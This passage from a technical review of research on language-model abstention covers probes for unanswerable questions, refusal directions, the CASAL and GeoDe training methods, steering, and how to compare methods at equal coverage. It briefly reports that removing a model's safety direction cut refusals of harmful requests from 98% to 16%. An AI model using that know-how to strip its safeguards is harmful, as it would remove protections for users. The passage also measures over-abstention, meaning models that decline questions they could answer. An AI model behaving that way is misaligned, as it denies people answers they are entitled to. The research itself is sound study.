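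A much larger gap between signal and behaviour appears in *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher ran Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,369 questions in SelfAware and trained a probe at each layer on the activations at the last prompt token. By layer 15, the probe distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on answerable questions and its accuracy on unanswerable ones, so always guessing the more common kind scores 50%. The model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

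The post describes this as a gap between knowledge and behaviour, but its table of replies also contains the answerable questions:

| Questions | Declined | Answered | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 24.4% |

The model declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones, though the difference could be chance. Its balanced accuracy was 48.5%, about the same as random guessing. If these figures are right, its decisions to decline were unrelated to whether a question was answerable, so too high a bar for declining would not by itself explain them.

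That would be surprising, and there are reasons to doubt it. For the same model on SelfAware, Nguyen and colleagues' margin made the right choice on 65.5% of questions, though the prompts and the mix of questions may differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The post also used a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to judge whether each reply was an answer. The researcher checked 15 of its judgements by hand and agreed with all of them, but that is compatible with an error rate as high as 18%.

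The judge may also have mistaken declines for answers more often than the reverse. Many SelfAware questions invite discussion, and a reasonable reply may mention that nobody knows before setting out several views. If the judge counted such replies as answers, the true rate of declining was higher than 24.4%. Some of the 641 declines on answerable questions may concern facts that this model did not know, in which case declining was correct.

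The probe's 97.4% calls for as much caution as the model's 24.4%. SelfAware's answerable questions come from trivia and reading datasets, while its unanswerable ones are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. Questions about who won a tournament and about the meaning of life differ in vocabulary, length and tone. A probe can therefore separate the two kinds by style, even if nothing in the model represents whether an answer exists. The researcher raises a similar worry, that the direction may track something like plausibility, but did not test it. A simple check would be to train a classifier on the words alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

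Another result in the post fits the style explanation. The unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than those it declined. The researcher found this very surprising and suggested that sillier questions might draw out a sillier persona. The result is easier to understand if the direction instead measures how open-ended a question sounds, since chatbots are most willing to discuss the most open-ended questions.

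Results from other datasets are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier reached 92% accuracy on KUQ, where unanswerable questions often sound like research topics, but only 75% on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to look like the answerable ones. On SelfAware, with the same Llama model and no training on that dataset, it reached 76%, compared with the probe's 97.4%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that signals of unanswerability transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, such as missing information, but does not establish whether models represent the different reasons separately. A probe trained on philosophical questions may therefore be poor at detecting that a passage lacks the answer.

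A direct way to test whether a model neglects its internal sign of unanswerability is to intervene when that sign appears. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* monitors a model's reasoning with a probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a probe of this kind on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, stopping the reasoning and telling the model to abstain whenever the probe classified a question as unanswerable. Abstention accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% when the same model was only instructed to stop if information was missing. The model was apparently already using most of the information the probe could detect, which the probe's accuracy alone would not have shown.

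### Whether knowledge-based abstention has its own mechanism

Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether their circuit also drives refusals of harmful requests. Several tokens in their abstention set, including "Sorry", "I" and "Unfortunately", begin both kinds of reply, so a shared final stage is plausible.

Son and colleagues argue that a model first commits to refusing and then selects the reason. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse as harmful, and an answerable version of each. Part of their evidence is the high cosine similarity, reported in the first section, between the directions for the two kinds of refusal. When they projected the shifts between declined and answered prompts onto the component specific to knowledge, the two kinds of refusal stayed close together through most of the network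 and separated only in the last layers. The shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two kinds raised the scores of words such as "presently" for missing knowledge, and "illegal" and "privacy" for harm.

Their steering results give some support to this account. Adding either direction generally increased refusals of prompts that the models would otherwise have answered, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. Adding the part specific to one kind changed the reason the model gave. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along the midline between them, but for two directions with cosine $c$ this number is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so it adds no information beyond the cosines.

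The matched prompts may also increase the overlap. The prompts that test missing knowledge use the same request forms as the harmful ones, but with a fictional or nonexistent target. A model asked for an invented person's phone number might decline because it does not recognise the name or because it treats phone numbers as private. Any prompt it declines for privacy would make the directions look more alike.

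*Two Refusals or One?* reports almost no overlap between the safety direction and the direction for missing knowledge in a Llama model. Their cosine averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. This is stronger evidence than the cosine because it shows that a model can lose most of one behaviour and keep the other. However, Itai and colleagues found some spillover in Qwen3-4B, in their example of the invented character Susie Trenton, so the two behaviours may be more closely linked in some models than in others.

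In *Two Refusals or One?*, removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe on the same activations reached 100% accuracy. Che and Li found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where inserting a direction for unfamiliar names had far more effect than removing it. One direction can be enough to make a model decline even if the model has other ways of doing so.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested this possibility for refusals more generally. They required a set of directions to cause refusals when added and stop them when removed, with the replies still coherent in both cases. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction met both requirements for harmful requests. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together failed for refusals of harmless requests,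 because removing them barely reduced refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Directions taken from harmful requests also did little to stop these refusals.

These models refused because they were instructed to, not because they lacked knowledge, so the experiment bears only indirectly on abstention. The instruction also stayed in the prompt, so later layers could read it again after the researchers removed the directions from the middle layers, which may explain part of the failure. The result still shows that success with one direction for harmful requests does not carry over to other kinds of declining. Nguyen and colleagues' circuit is also hard to reduce to a single direction. It is spread over 16 to 64 parts, and their classifier, which read the parts' contributions separately, did better than the model, which added them up.

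## Using the internal signal in training

Applying the same steering to every question mostly shifts the threshold for declining. A probe separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot, but doesn't change what the model does. Training could combine the two by changing the weights so that the model's activations shift towards declining on questions it cannot answer and towards answering on the rest.

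*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* does this and compares the result with other kinds of training and with run-time steering. Researchers at Meta and New York University published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. CASAL stands for "contrastive activation steering for amortized learning". "Amortized" means that training builds the effect of steering into the model once, so nobody has to add a vector each time the model runs.

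### How CASAL works

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. CASAL has three steps:

1. The researchers sort questions into known and unknown by the rule from the first section: at least seven of ten sampled answers right, or at least seven wrong.
2. The researchers record the residual stream at the last token of each question, at layer 16. They subtract the average for known questions from the average for unknown ones, which gives a vector $v$. They then add four times $v$ to the activation of every unknown question and subtract four times $v$ from that of every known question. The shifted activations are the targets.
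3. They copy layer 16 out of the model, train one of its weight matrices until the layer's output comes close to the targets, and put the trained matrix back.

If $a(x)$ is the original activation for question $x$ and $\hat a(x)$ is the output of the layer in training, the targets and the loss are

$$t(x) = a(x) \pm \alpha v, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\lVert t(x)-\hat a(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\lVert t(x)-\hat a(x)\rVert^2,$$

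with a plus sign for unknown questions, a minus sign for known ones and $\alpha = 4$. On average, the targets for the two groups lie nine times as far apart as the original activations.

The two opposite signs distinguish this from ordinary steering. The layer receives only the activation from the layer below, without the label. If it added the same vector to every question, its output would move closer to one group's targets and further from the other's, and the loss would not fall. To reduce the loss, the layer has to respond differently to the two groups.

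Squared error also determines how differently. Suppose that, counting the two groups equally, a share $p(x)$ of the questions with an incoming activation like this one are unknown. The output with the lowest loss is then the average of their targets:

$$\hat a(x) = a(x) + \alpha\,(2p(x)-1)\,v.$$

If the incoming activation does not distinguish the groups, $p$ is 0.5 and the layer adds nothing. If 90% of the questions with a given activation are unknown, the layer adds 80% of the full push towards declining. An ideally trained layer would therefore act as both a probe and a steering vector, with a push that grows with the probe's confidence. A single matrix can only approximate this, and can use only information that has already reached layer 16.

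CASAL never shows the model an example of declining, so the later layers have to turn the shifted activation into "I don't have information on that". Llama could already do this, since it declined about half of the unknown TriviaQA questions before training. CASAL might do little for models that never decline, such as Qwen3-14B in Brzezinka's Polish tests.

### CASAL against other kinds of training

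The researchers trained the same model with three other methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO. All four methods used the same known and unknown labels. SFT resembles refusal-aware tuning. DPO trains on pairs of replies to the same question and makes the preferred reply more likely than the other.

The next table gives results on questions from a different part of each dataset than the training questions. For TriviaQA, training used the Wikipedia portion and testing used the web portion. The last column assumes equal numbers of known and unknown questions. Under that assumption, declining at random would lose 1.9 correct answers per hallucination avoided on TriviaQA and 1.2 on PopQA.

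| Test set | Training | Hallucination rate | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions | Correct answers lost per hallucination avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | n/a |
| TriviaQA | SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 0.49 |
| TriviaQA | CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 0.31 |
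| PopQA | None | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% | n/a |
| PopQA | SFT | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% | 0.11 |
| PopQA | DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% | 0.14 |
| PopQA | GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% | 0.20 |
| PopQA | CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% | 0.13 |

All four methods cut hallucinations by similar amounts. CASAL had the lowest hallucination rate on both datasets, but its lead over the next best method was less than a point, within the reported margins of error. It had a clearer advantage on TriviaQA, where it led the model to decline fewer known questions than the other methods did.

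Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the untrained model's rates on PopQA imply an AUROC of 0.57, and each of the four methods raises it to about 0.86 or 0.87. On TriviaQA, CASAL raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, while the other three methods leave it at 0.83 or 0.84, so they only shifted the threshold. The PopQA result suggests that good labels matter more than whether training acts on the words of a reply or on the activations.

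Llama can answer a much larger share of TriviaQA than of PopQA. In the web portion of TriviaQA, it can answer nearly three questions for every one it cannot. With that mix, CASAL would lose 0.86 correct answers for each hallucination avoided, compared with 5.2 for declining questions at random.

A separate table in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* covers only known questions. In that table, CASAL lowered accuracy on PopQA from 91.1% to 85.1%, barely changed it on TriviaQA (95.8% to 95.3%), and raised it slightly on EntityQA, the set of players, films, cities and songs that Ferrando and colleagues built. The paper's heading for these results, that CASAL does not degrade performance on known queries, is not true of PopQA. DPO scored 90.3% on PopQA in this table but 84.0% in the one above, so results for the same method and dataset vary by several points between experiments.

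CASAL had little effect on general ability. It scored 68.0% on MMLU, the same as the untrained model, and 77.0% on GSM8K mathematics problems, where the untrained model scored 77.5%. This is reassuring because training adjusted the new matrix only for the last token of each question, but the matrix processes every token the model reads or writes.

The fairness of the comparison depends on the settings used for the competing methods, which the paper describes only briefly. It gives no reward function for GRPO, although the size of the abstention reward can determine whether a model declines every question or none. It describes DPO as training the model to prefer an answer over a refusal. On questions the model can't answer, this would train it to hallucinate, so the description must be incomplete.

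### Replies that count as both correct and declined

The researchers scored the replies by text matching. A reply to a known question counts as declining if it contains any of a list of phrases, such as "do not have" or "difficult to", and as correct if it contains the right answer, so the same reply can count as both. On PopQA, the untrained model declined 18% of known questions and answered 91% correctly. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its replies must have contained both a listed phrase and the right answer.

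For CASAL on PopQA, the two rates add up to 103%. Accuracy fell by nearly seven points while the share of declined questions rose by only one, so some hedged but correct replies may have become plain refusals. The table's last column avoids part of this problem by measuring the model's loss with accuracy instead of the share declined.

The same phrase matching affects the hallucination rate, which is the share of replies to unknown questions that contain none of the phrases. In one sample reply after training, the model said it did not have information on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, then offered a different duke with dates of birth and death, and this counts as declining. Some replies that do decline are probably counted as hallucinations, because many of the sample replies open with "I am unable to verify" or "I couldn't find", and neither phrase is on the published list.

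### Data and computing

With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat the hallucination rates that the other methods reached with 12,800, which makes it useful where developers have few labelled questions.

The researchers also estimate that CASAL needs about one-thirtieth as much computation per token as LoRA, the low-compute form of fine-tuning that the comparison methods used. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, but it still has to run the whole model to compute its loss. CASAL's loss depends on one layer, so its training step runs only that layer.

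This estimate counts only the third step. Before it, the researchers run each question through the model once to record the activations. By their own accounting, this takes about as much computation as one LoRA pass, or half that if they stop at layer 16. The estimate also omits the computation LoRA needs to pass gradients back through the frozen layers. With both included, CASAL would use roughly a fifth to a tenth of LoRA's computation over three rounds of training. Every method also needs the ten sampled answers per question, which reduces the relative saving further. CASAL's training takes only two to five minutes on one graphics processor.

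### Steering at run time

The paper's appendix compares CASAL with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference between average activations while the model runs. The researchers tried both methods at each layer, and both reduced hallucinations, most in layers 10 to 20. On known questions, accuracy with CAA fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, whereas CASAL kept it at about 70% to 80% or more in the middle layers.

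This agrees with what Lavi and colleagues found when they steered every question at full strength. But the comparison favours CASAL more than it should, because the most striking result for CAA comes from layer 30, close to the output, where nobody would choose to steer. The paper is also inconsistent about what went wrong at that layer. The text attributes the lost answers to a sharp rise in refusals, but the figure's caption gives a refusal rate on known questions of about 10% to 15% for both methods. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers became wrong or garbled replies.

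A method closer to CASAL would probe the activations first and steer only the questions the probe flags. Sadeghi and Becker found that this helped in all three of their models. Like CASAL, it uses the signal to decide which questions to steer, but it does not change the weights. The CASAL paper does not test this method. Its comparison therefore shows that selective steering beats indiscriminate steering, but not whether building the selectivity into the weights adds anything beyond convenience.

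### Transfer to other questions and models

A model trained on TriviaQA might learn only what difficult trivia questions look like. The CASAL paper therefore tests the trained models on EntityQA. Its main claim is that CASAL cut the hallucination rate there from 50.7% to 11.7%.

| Training on TriviaQA | Hallucination rate on EntityQA | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
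| None (as printed) | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

The first row is probably wrong. Its hallucination rate and accuracy, 50.74% and 95.82%, match the untrained model's figures on the web portion of TriviaQA to two decimal places. The row also disagrees with the table of known questions, which gives the untrained model an accuracy of 88.6% and a declining rate of 8.9% on EntityQA. The same row appears in the September 2025 preprint of *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* and in the December version, which added GRPO. CASAL's reported hallucination rate on the TriviaQA training questions also changed, from 28.8% in September to 18.2% in December.

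The size of the drop is unknown without a reliable starting point. The comparison between trained models does not depend on the first row, though, and CASAL did best on all three measures. The rates imply an AUROC of about 0.95 for CASAL, 0.93 for GRPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.81 for SFT. GRPO's figures varied by four to six points between runs, so its gap with CASAL is uncertain, but the gap between CASAL and SFT is wide. Supervised tuning also transferred poorly from TriviaQA in Zhu and colleagues' tests. However, EntityQA is fairly easy, since a model can do well on it by detecting unfamiliar names.

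CASAL also worked on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only 8 of 64 small sub-networks per layer. Known and unknown questions mostly activated the same sub-networks. CASAL lowered the hallucination rate by 42.9 percentage points with no change in accuracy on known questions.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, the researchers changed only the part that processes language. On questions about pictures of food, the hallucination rate fell from 72.4% to 33.3%, but the share of known questions declined rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. SFT gave similar results, 35.1% and 24.3%. Reported accuracy on known questions rose to 90.4%, so at least 15.8% of replies to those questions must have counted as both correct and declined.

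### The questions that drop out

CASAL classifies questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten as neither known nor unknown, so it does not train on them. The main tables also leave these questions out, reporting hallucination rates for unknown questions and accuracy for known ones.

The paper reports that the rule drops only 7.4% of TriviaQA, 5.4% of PopQA and 3.1% of EntityQA. The researchers sampled answers with little randomness, so the answers to most questions were nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

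Even a small group of dropped questions can affect the totals. In the web portion of TriviaQA, the model would get about half of the 5,831 dropped questions right. If CASAL made it decline them all, the model would lose about 2,900 more correct answers, doubling the number lost. It would also avoid about as many wrong answers, so the number of correct answers lost per hallucination avoided would rise only from 0.86 to about 0.93.

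The researchers also varied the cut-off from three to eight. At five or lower, no question is excluded, because ten attempts always include at least five right or five wrong answers. They report that CASAL still worked across this range, with accuracy above 77% on known questions and hallucination rates below 8%. Excluding the middle questions therefore does not seem essential, although lower cut-offs reduced accuracy because "known" then included questions that the model often got wrong.

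### Choosing training examples with a probe

An and colleagues use the internal signal earlier in the process, to decide which examples a model should train on. Their method, GeoDe, starts by asking the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and training a probe to predict which ones it answers correctly. The probe reads the last layer's activation $x$ just before the reply begins. With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the distance of a question from the probe's boundary is

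$$d(x) = \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

which is positive on the side of questions the model should get right. They compute this for the rest of the TriviaQA training questions and keep the quarter that lies farthest from the boundary on either side. Questions on the positive side keep their recorded answer, and those on the negative side get "I don't know". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning follows.

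The filter discards the questions on which the probe is least reliable. In the tenth of the data nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to guessing.

An and colleagues compare methods by a reliability score, which combines an F1 score for answering known questions with one for declining unknown ones. The next table shows this score for Qwen3-8B trained on different sets of examples. All the models were trained on TriviaQA, so the Natural Questions scores measure how well the training transfers to another dataset.

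| Training examples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from one answer per question (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Labels from the probe, no filtering | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Nearest quarter to the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |

GeoDe scored highest, but by small amounts. Asking each question ten times and keeping those with consistent answers gave a little under half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning on TriviaQA, with no access to the activations. A second version of GeoDe, in which the probe reads the activation after the model has written an answer, scored 75.6 and 60.0, no better than this filter. The distance is still a useful substitute when sampling ten answers per question would take too much compute. Compared with keeping a quarter of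 the data, keeping more lowered the TriviaQA score by about two points, and keeping only a sixteenth lowered it by more than nine.

The reliability score can also hide a loss of correct answers. An and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama on questions with a retrieved passage that contained the answer, so ideally the models would answer every one. Without tuning, 71.2% of replies were right and 28.8% wrong. After GeoDe, 51.5% were right and 9.2% wrong, a loss of one correct answer for every wrong one avoided. Training on the probe's labels without filtering gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong, a loss of 0.25 correct answers for every wrong one avoided. When the researchers added a related but unhelpful passage, the model trained without filtering lost almost no correct answers, while GeoDe lost about 0.6 for every wrong one avoided.

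Training only on clear cases may therefore make a model stricter on questions outside its training data. An and colleagues found that raising the share of answerable examples, with the total fixed at 20,000 questions, increased both correct and wrong answers. They conclude that this kind of tuning cannot eliminate both hallucination and over-abstention at once.

### Steering while a model learns new facts

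Internal directions can also keep other training from weakening a model's tendency to decline questions it cannot answer. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can erase this tendency. One explanation is that the model cannot tell new facts from invented ones, since neither appeared in its earlier training. Learning to state many unfamiliar facts may therefore make it more likely to state anything unfamiliar.

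Preventative steering counters this by adding to the model's activations, during training, a vector associated with making things up. Because the vector already pushes the activations in that direction, the model can fit the new facts without shifting its weights the same way. Developers stop adding the vector after training. Steering at run time instead pushes the trained model away from making things up whenever it replies.

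Researchers tested both kinds of steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 facts from after the model's training data ended, each reworded as 20 short conversations. Before training, the model got about 6% of these facts right, because it could guess some from older knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. A language model rated hallucination from 0 to 100, and the researchers increased each kind of steering until the rating returned to its original level of about 20.

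| Method | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at run time | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Run-time steering also lowered the model's MMLU score substantially, while preventative steering left it intact. This is probably because a vector that pushes against unfamiliar statements at run time also suppresses the new facts, which are still fairly unfamiliar to the model.

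The hallucination rating came from only 20 questions with ten replies each. The experiment did not measure over-abstention, and a model that declined every question would get a very low rating. When the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary medical data, which does not cause hallucination, preventative steering lowered the rating from its original level to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so it would not detect whether the model had begun to decline open questions it could answer.

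## Comparing the methods at equal coverage

Researchers have tested these methods on different models, questions and settings, so the published hallucination rates are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would run every method on the same model and questions, vary how strongly each one pushes the model to decline, and compare hallucination rates at equal coverage, since a method can always lower its rate by answering fewer questions.

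At equal coverage, one error rate is enough to rank the methods. If a share $u$ of the questions are unknown, $H$ is the hallucination rate and $O$ is over-abstention, then coverage is

$$C = uH + (1-u)(1-O).$$

When $C$ and $u$ stay the same, a method with a lower $H$ must also have a lower $O$. In the 1,000-question example from the first section, where 400 questions are unknown, a method with a hallucination rate ten points lower at the same coverage attempts 40 fewer unknown questions and 40 more known ones.

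Almost every method has a setting that experimenters can vary to match coverage. Steering has a strength, a probe has a cut-off, and reinforcement learning has an abstention reward, though changing the reward requires retraining. For an instructed or fine-tuned model, experimenters can add a constant to the scores of the words that begin a decline, much as Hasanov and colleagues did with their logit bias. The same judge should decide which replies count as declining for every method, since changing only the judge changed the abstention rate in Che and Li's experiment.

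### Why one pair of numbers misleads

Sadeghi and Becker tried three versions of steering towards "unknown". The first steered every question, the second steered only questions that a probe flagged, and the third steered only questions where the model was unusually uncertain about the first token of its answer. The third version needs the model's token probabilities but no probe. The table, calculated from their percentages, gives the number of uncertain errors and correct answers that turned into abstentions.

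| Model | Steered questions | Uncertain errors withheld | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All | 80 of 180 | 63 of 845 |
| Llama | Flagged by probe | 52 | 21 |
| Llama | Flagged by first-token uncertainty | 72 | 29 |
| Qwen | All | 37 of 123 | 14 of 472 |
| Qwen | Flagged by probe | 31 | 4 |
| Qwen | Flagged by first-token uncertainty | 28 | 6 |
| Gemma | All | 60 of 328 | 5 of 644 |
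| Gemma | Flagged by probe | 57 | 4 |
| Gemma | Flagged by first-token uncertainty | 59 | 4 |

The vector had the same strength each time, and unflagged questions kept their original answers, so both gates withheld fewer errors and lost fewer correct answers than ungated steering. These two differences don't show which method is better. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80% of the benefit while losing no more than half as many correct answers. In Llama, the probe gate failed this test because it kept only 65% of the benefit, though it lost a third as many correct answers. But when they compared the methods at an equal loss of correct answers, the probe gate withheld more uncertain errors than ungated steering.

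The two gates were about equally good in Llama, where each lost 0.4 correct answers for every uncertain error withheld. The probe was better in Qwen (0.13 against 0.21), but that difference comes from only a few questions.

Many papers report a single result per method instead of a curve. A developer can still reach other levels of coverage by using the method on a random share of the questions and the original model on the rest. Using the method on half the questions gives half its effect, both good and bad. The same approach allows a comparison between the instruction and CRaFT, a fine-tuning method that Zhu and colleagues tested on the same LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct model. On MMLU, the model attempted 67% of questions with the instruction and 63% after CRaFT. Using the CRaFT model on 89% of the questions and the untuned model on the others would raise coverage to 67%. On ARC-Challenge, the model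 attempted more questions after CRaFT than with the instruction, so matching coverage means having the CRaFT model decline some extra questions at random.

| Test set | Coverage | Instruction: correct / wrong | CRaFT at the same coverage: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0% | 50.0 / 17.0 | 54.8 / 12.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.7% | 65.3 / 14.4 | 68.0 / 11.7 |
| TriviaQA | 74.7% | 53.9 / 20.8 | 53.9 / 20.8 |
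| Natural Questions | 69.7% | 31.1 / 38.6 | 28.2 / 41.5 |

Fine-tuning was better than the instruction on exam questions, equally good on TriviaQA and worse on Natural Questions. But mixing two models at random is a crude way to move a cut-off. A cut-off based on the tuned model's own uncertainty would probably do better, so these figures understate CRaFT a little.

### Why constant steering trades and rarely gains

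Nguyen and colleagues' commit-abstain margin $\Delta(x)$ helps to explain why adding the same vector to every question seldom improves a model's choices. The model starts to answer when the margin is positive. Suppose steering lowers the margin on question $x$ by $s(x)$:

$$\Delta'(x) = \Delta(x) - s(x).$$

If $s(x)$ equals the same number $c$ for every question, the steered model answers whenever $\Delta(x) > c$. The questions stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. An experimenter could get the same decisions without a steering vector by moving the cut-off from 0 to $c$.

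For a small vector $v$, the push is roughly $s(x) = -\,g(x)\cdot v$, where $g(x)$ describes how sensitive the margin is to each number in the activation. The push is nearly constant if $g(x)$ is similar across questions, which is most plausible near the output, where little computation remains between the edit and the token scores.

Separation depends on how far apart the average margins are for known and unknown questions, relative to the spread within each group. Steering that pushes every margin by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. To improve separation, steering has to push harder on unknown questions than on known ones, by enough to outweigh any extra spread it adds. Suppose half the questions are known, the margins average +3 on known questions and +1 on unknown ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

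| Push towards declining | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% | 7% | 0.76 |
| 2 on every question | 50% | 31% | 31% | 0.76 |
| 2 on average, varying at random (standard deviation 2) | 50% | 36% | 36% | 0.69 |
| 2.5 on unknown questions, 1.5 on known ones | 50% | 23% | 23% | 0.86 |

The last three rows have the same coverage, so we can rank them by hallucination rate alone. An uneven push is worse than a constant one if the unevenness is unrelated to what the model knows.

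Several results fit the constant-push account. AUROC barely changed when Nguyen and colleagues amplified parts of their circuit. A constant push could also explain why Sadeghi and Becker's steering looked selective, since it would convert uncertain errors first if their margins are close to zero. Random directions also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, and this effect grew when Sadeghi and Becker increased the steering strength.

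*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions where it could choose one of the answer options or abstain. Steering made it abstain less, mainly by moving confidence from the abstention option to the answer options. How the model turned confidence into a choice hardly changed. The results do not show that confidence moved equally on every question.

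The assumption that a vector pushes every question equally can fail in several ways. Later layers are not linear, so the same vector can have a large effect on one question and almost none on another. The rescaling before each layer also weakens a fixed vector where the activation is long. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by scaling their vector to the length of each activation. The margin also compares only the leading tokens, and a vector that lowers the score of "The" may not lower the score of "Paris". A very strong vector can also overwhelm the activation's information about the question, which probably explains why separation nearly vanished when Lavi and colleagues steered at full strength.

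### Pushes that depend on the question

One way to push harder on the questions a model should decline is to let a classifier decide which questions to steer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this on harmful requests, where the labels are clearer than they are for missing knowledge. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve assumption.

| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | Implied AUROC |
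|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 69% | 0.89 |
| On every prompt | 96% | 68% | 36% | 0.82 |
| Only on prompts classified as unsafe | 86% | 9% | 66% | 0.96 |

Steering every prompt halved the model's exam score and made it worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Conditional steering avoided nearly all of this harm, but the improvement in telling them apart comes from the classifier that selects which prompts to steer. A system with such a classifier could return a fixed refusal instead of steering.

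*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for wrong answers. A probe could detect a model's errors on medical questions, but no fixed steering vector reliably corrected them. Adding one of the vectors to every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Withholding the answers the probe rated least likely to be correct, however, raised accuracy on the rest. The test set was half right and half wrong answers, an easier mix than most users' questions would produce.

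Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, let the strength vary as well. Their method, MERA, is short for "mechanistic error reduction with abstention", but here "abstention" means that the method leaves the activations alone, not that the model declines to answer. A linear probe with weights $w$ estimates the model's error from the activation $h$. MERA then makes the smallest change that brings the estimate down to a threshold $\alpha$:

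$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w\cdot h \le \alpha,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w\cdot h > \alpha.\end{cases}$$

The push is stronger the further the estimate lies above the threshold. To choose $\alpha$, Hedström and colleagues try ten values on $N$ labelled questions. They accept one only if accuracy improves by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2K/\delta)/(2N)}$, where $K$ is the number of values tried and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With 1,000 questions and a risk of 1%, the improvement must exceed about six percentage points. If no value passes, MERA does not steer.

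The tests of MERA used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. MERA worked best on simple classification, such as spotting spam, where it removed up to 87% of the remaining errors. On MMLU questions, it improved 3 of 24 combinations of model, question set and scoring method, slightly worsened 2 and left 19 unchanged. This makes sense if the models lack the facts, because steering along a direction cannot supply them.

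*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA suits tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varied MERA's threshold to trace a full curve of toxicity against MMLU accuracy. Abstention research needs this kind of comparison. MERA's curve was worse than the paper's own method in most settings and similar in Gemma 2 2B. Hedström and colleagues suggest using MERA for refusals in future but did not test this. The calibration step would carry over easily, with correct answers minus wrong ones as the quantity to improve.

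A second route is to train the model so that the push depends on the question, as CASAL does.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same topics

The most direct comparison of the three families uses a different task, in which a model must decline every question about a chosen topic. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, NAACL 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task called SELECT. It covers 394 harmless concepts, such as rivers, arranged in a tree taken from a public database of facts, and 156 combinations of concepts, such as books about people. GPT-4o wrote the questions.

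A model told or trained to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile. *Generalization* is the share of questions about such narrower concepts that it declines. It should still answer questions about oceans or about bodies of water in general, and *specificity* is the share of these that it answers.

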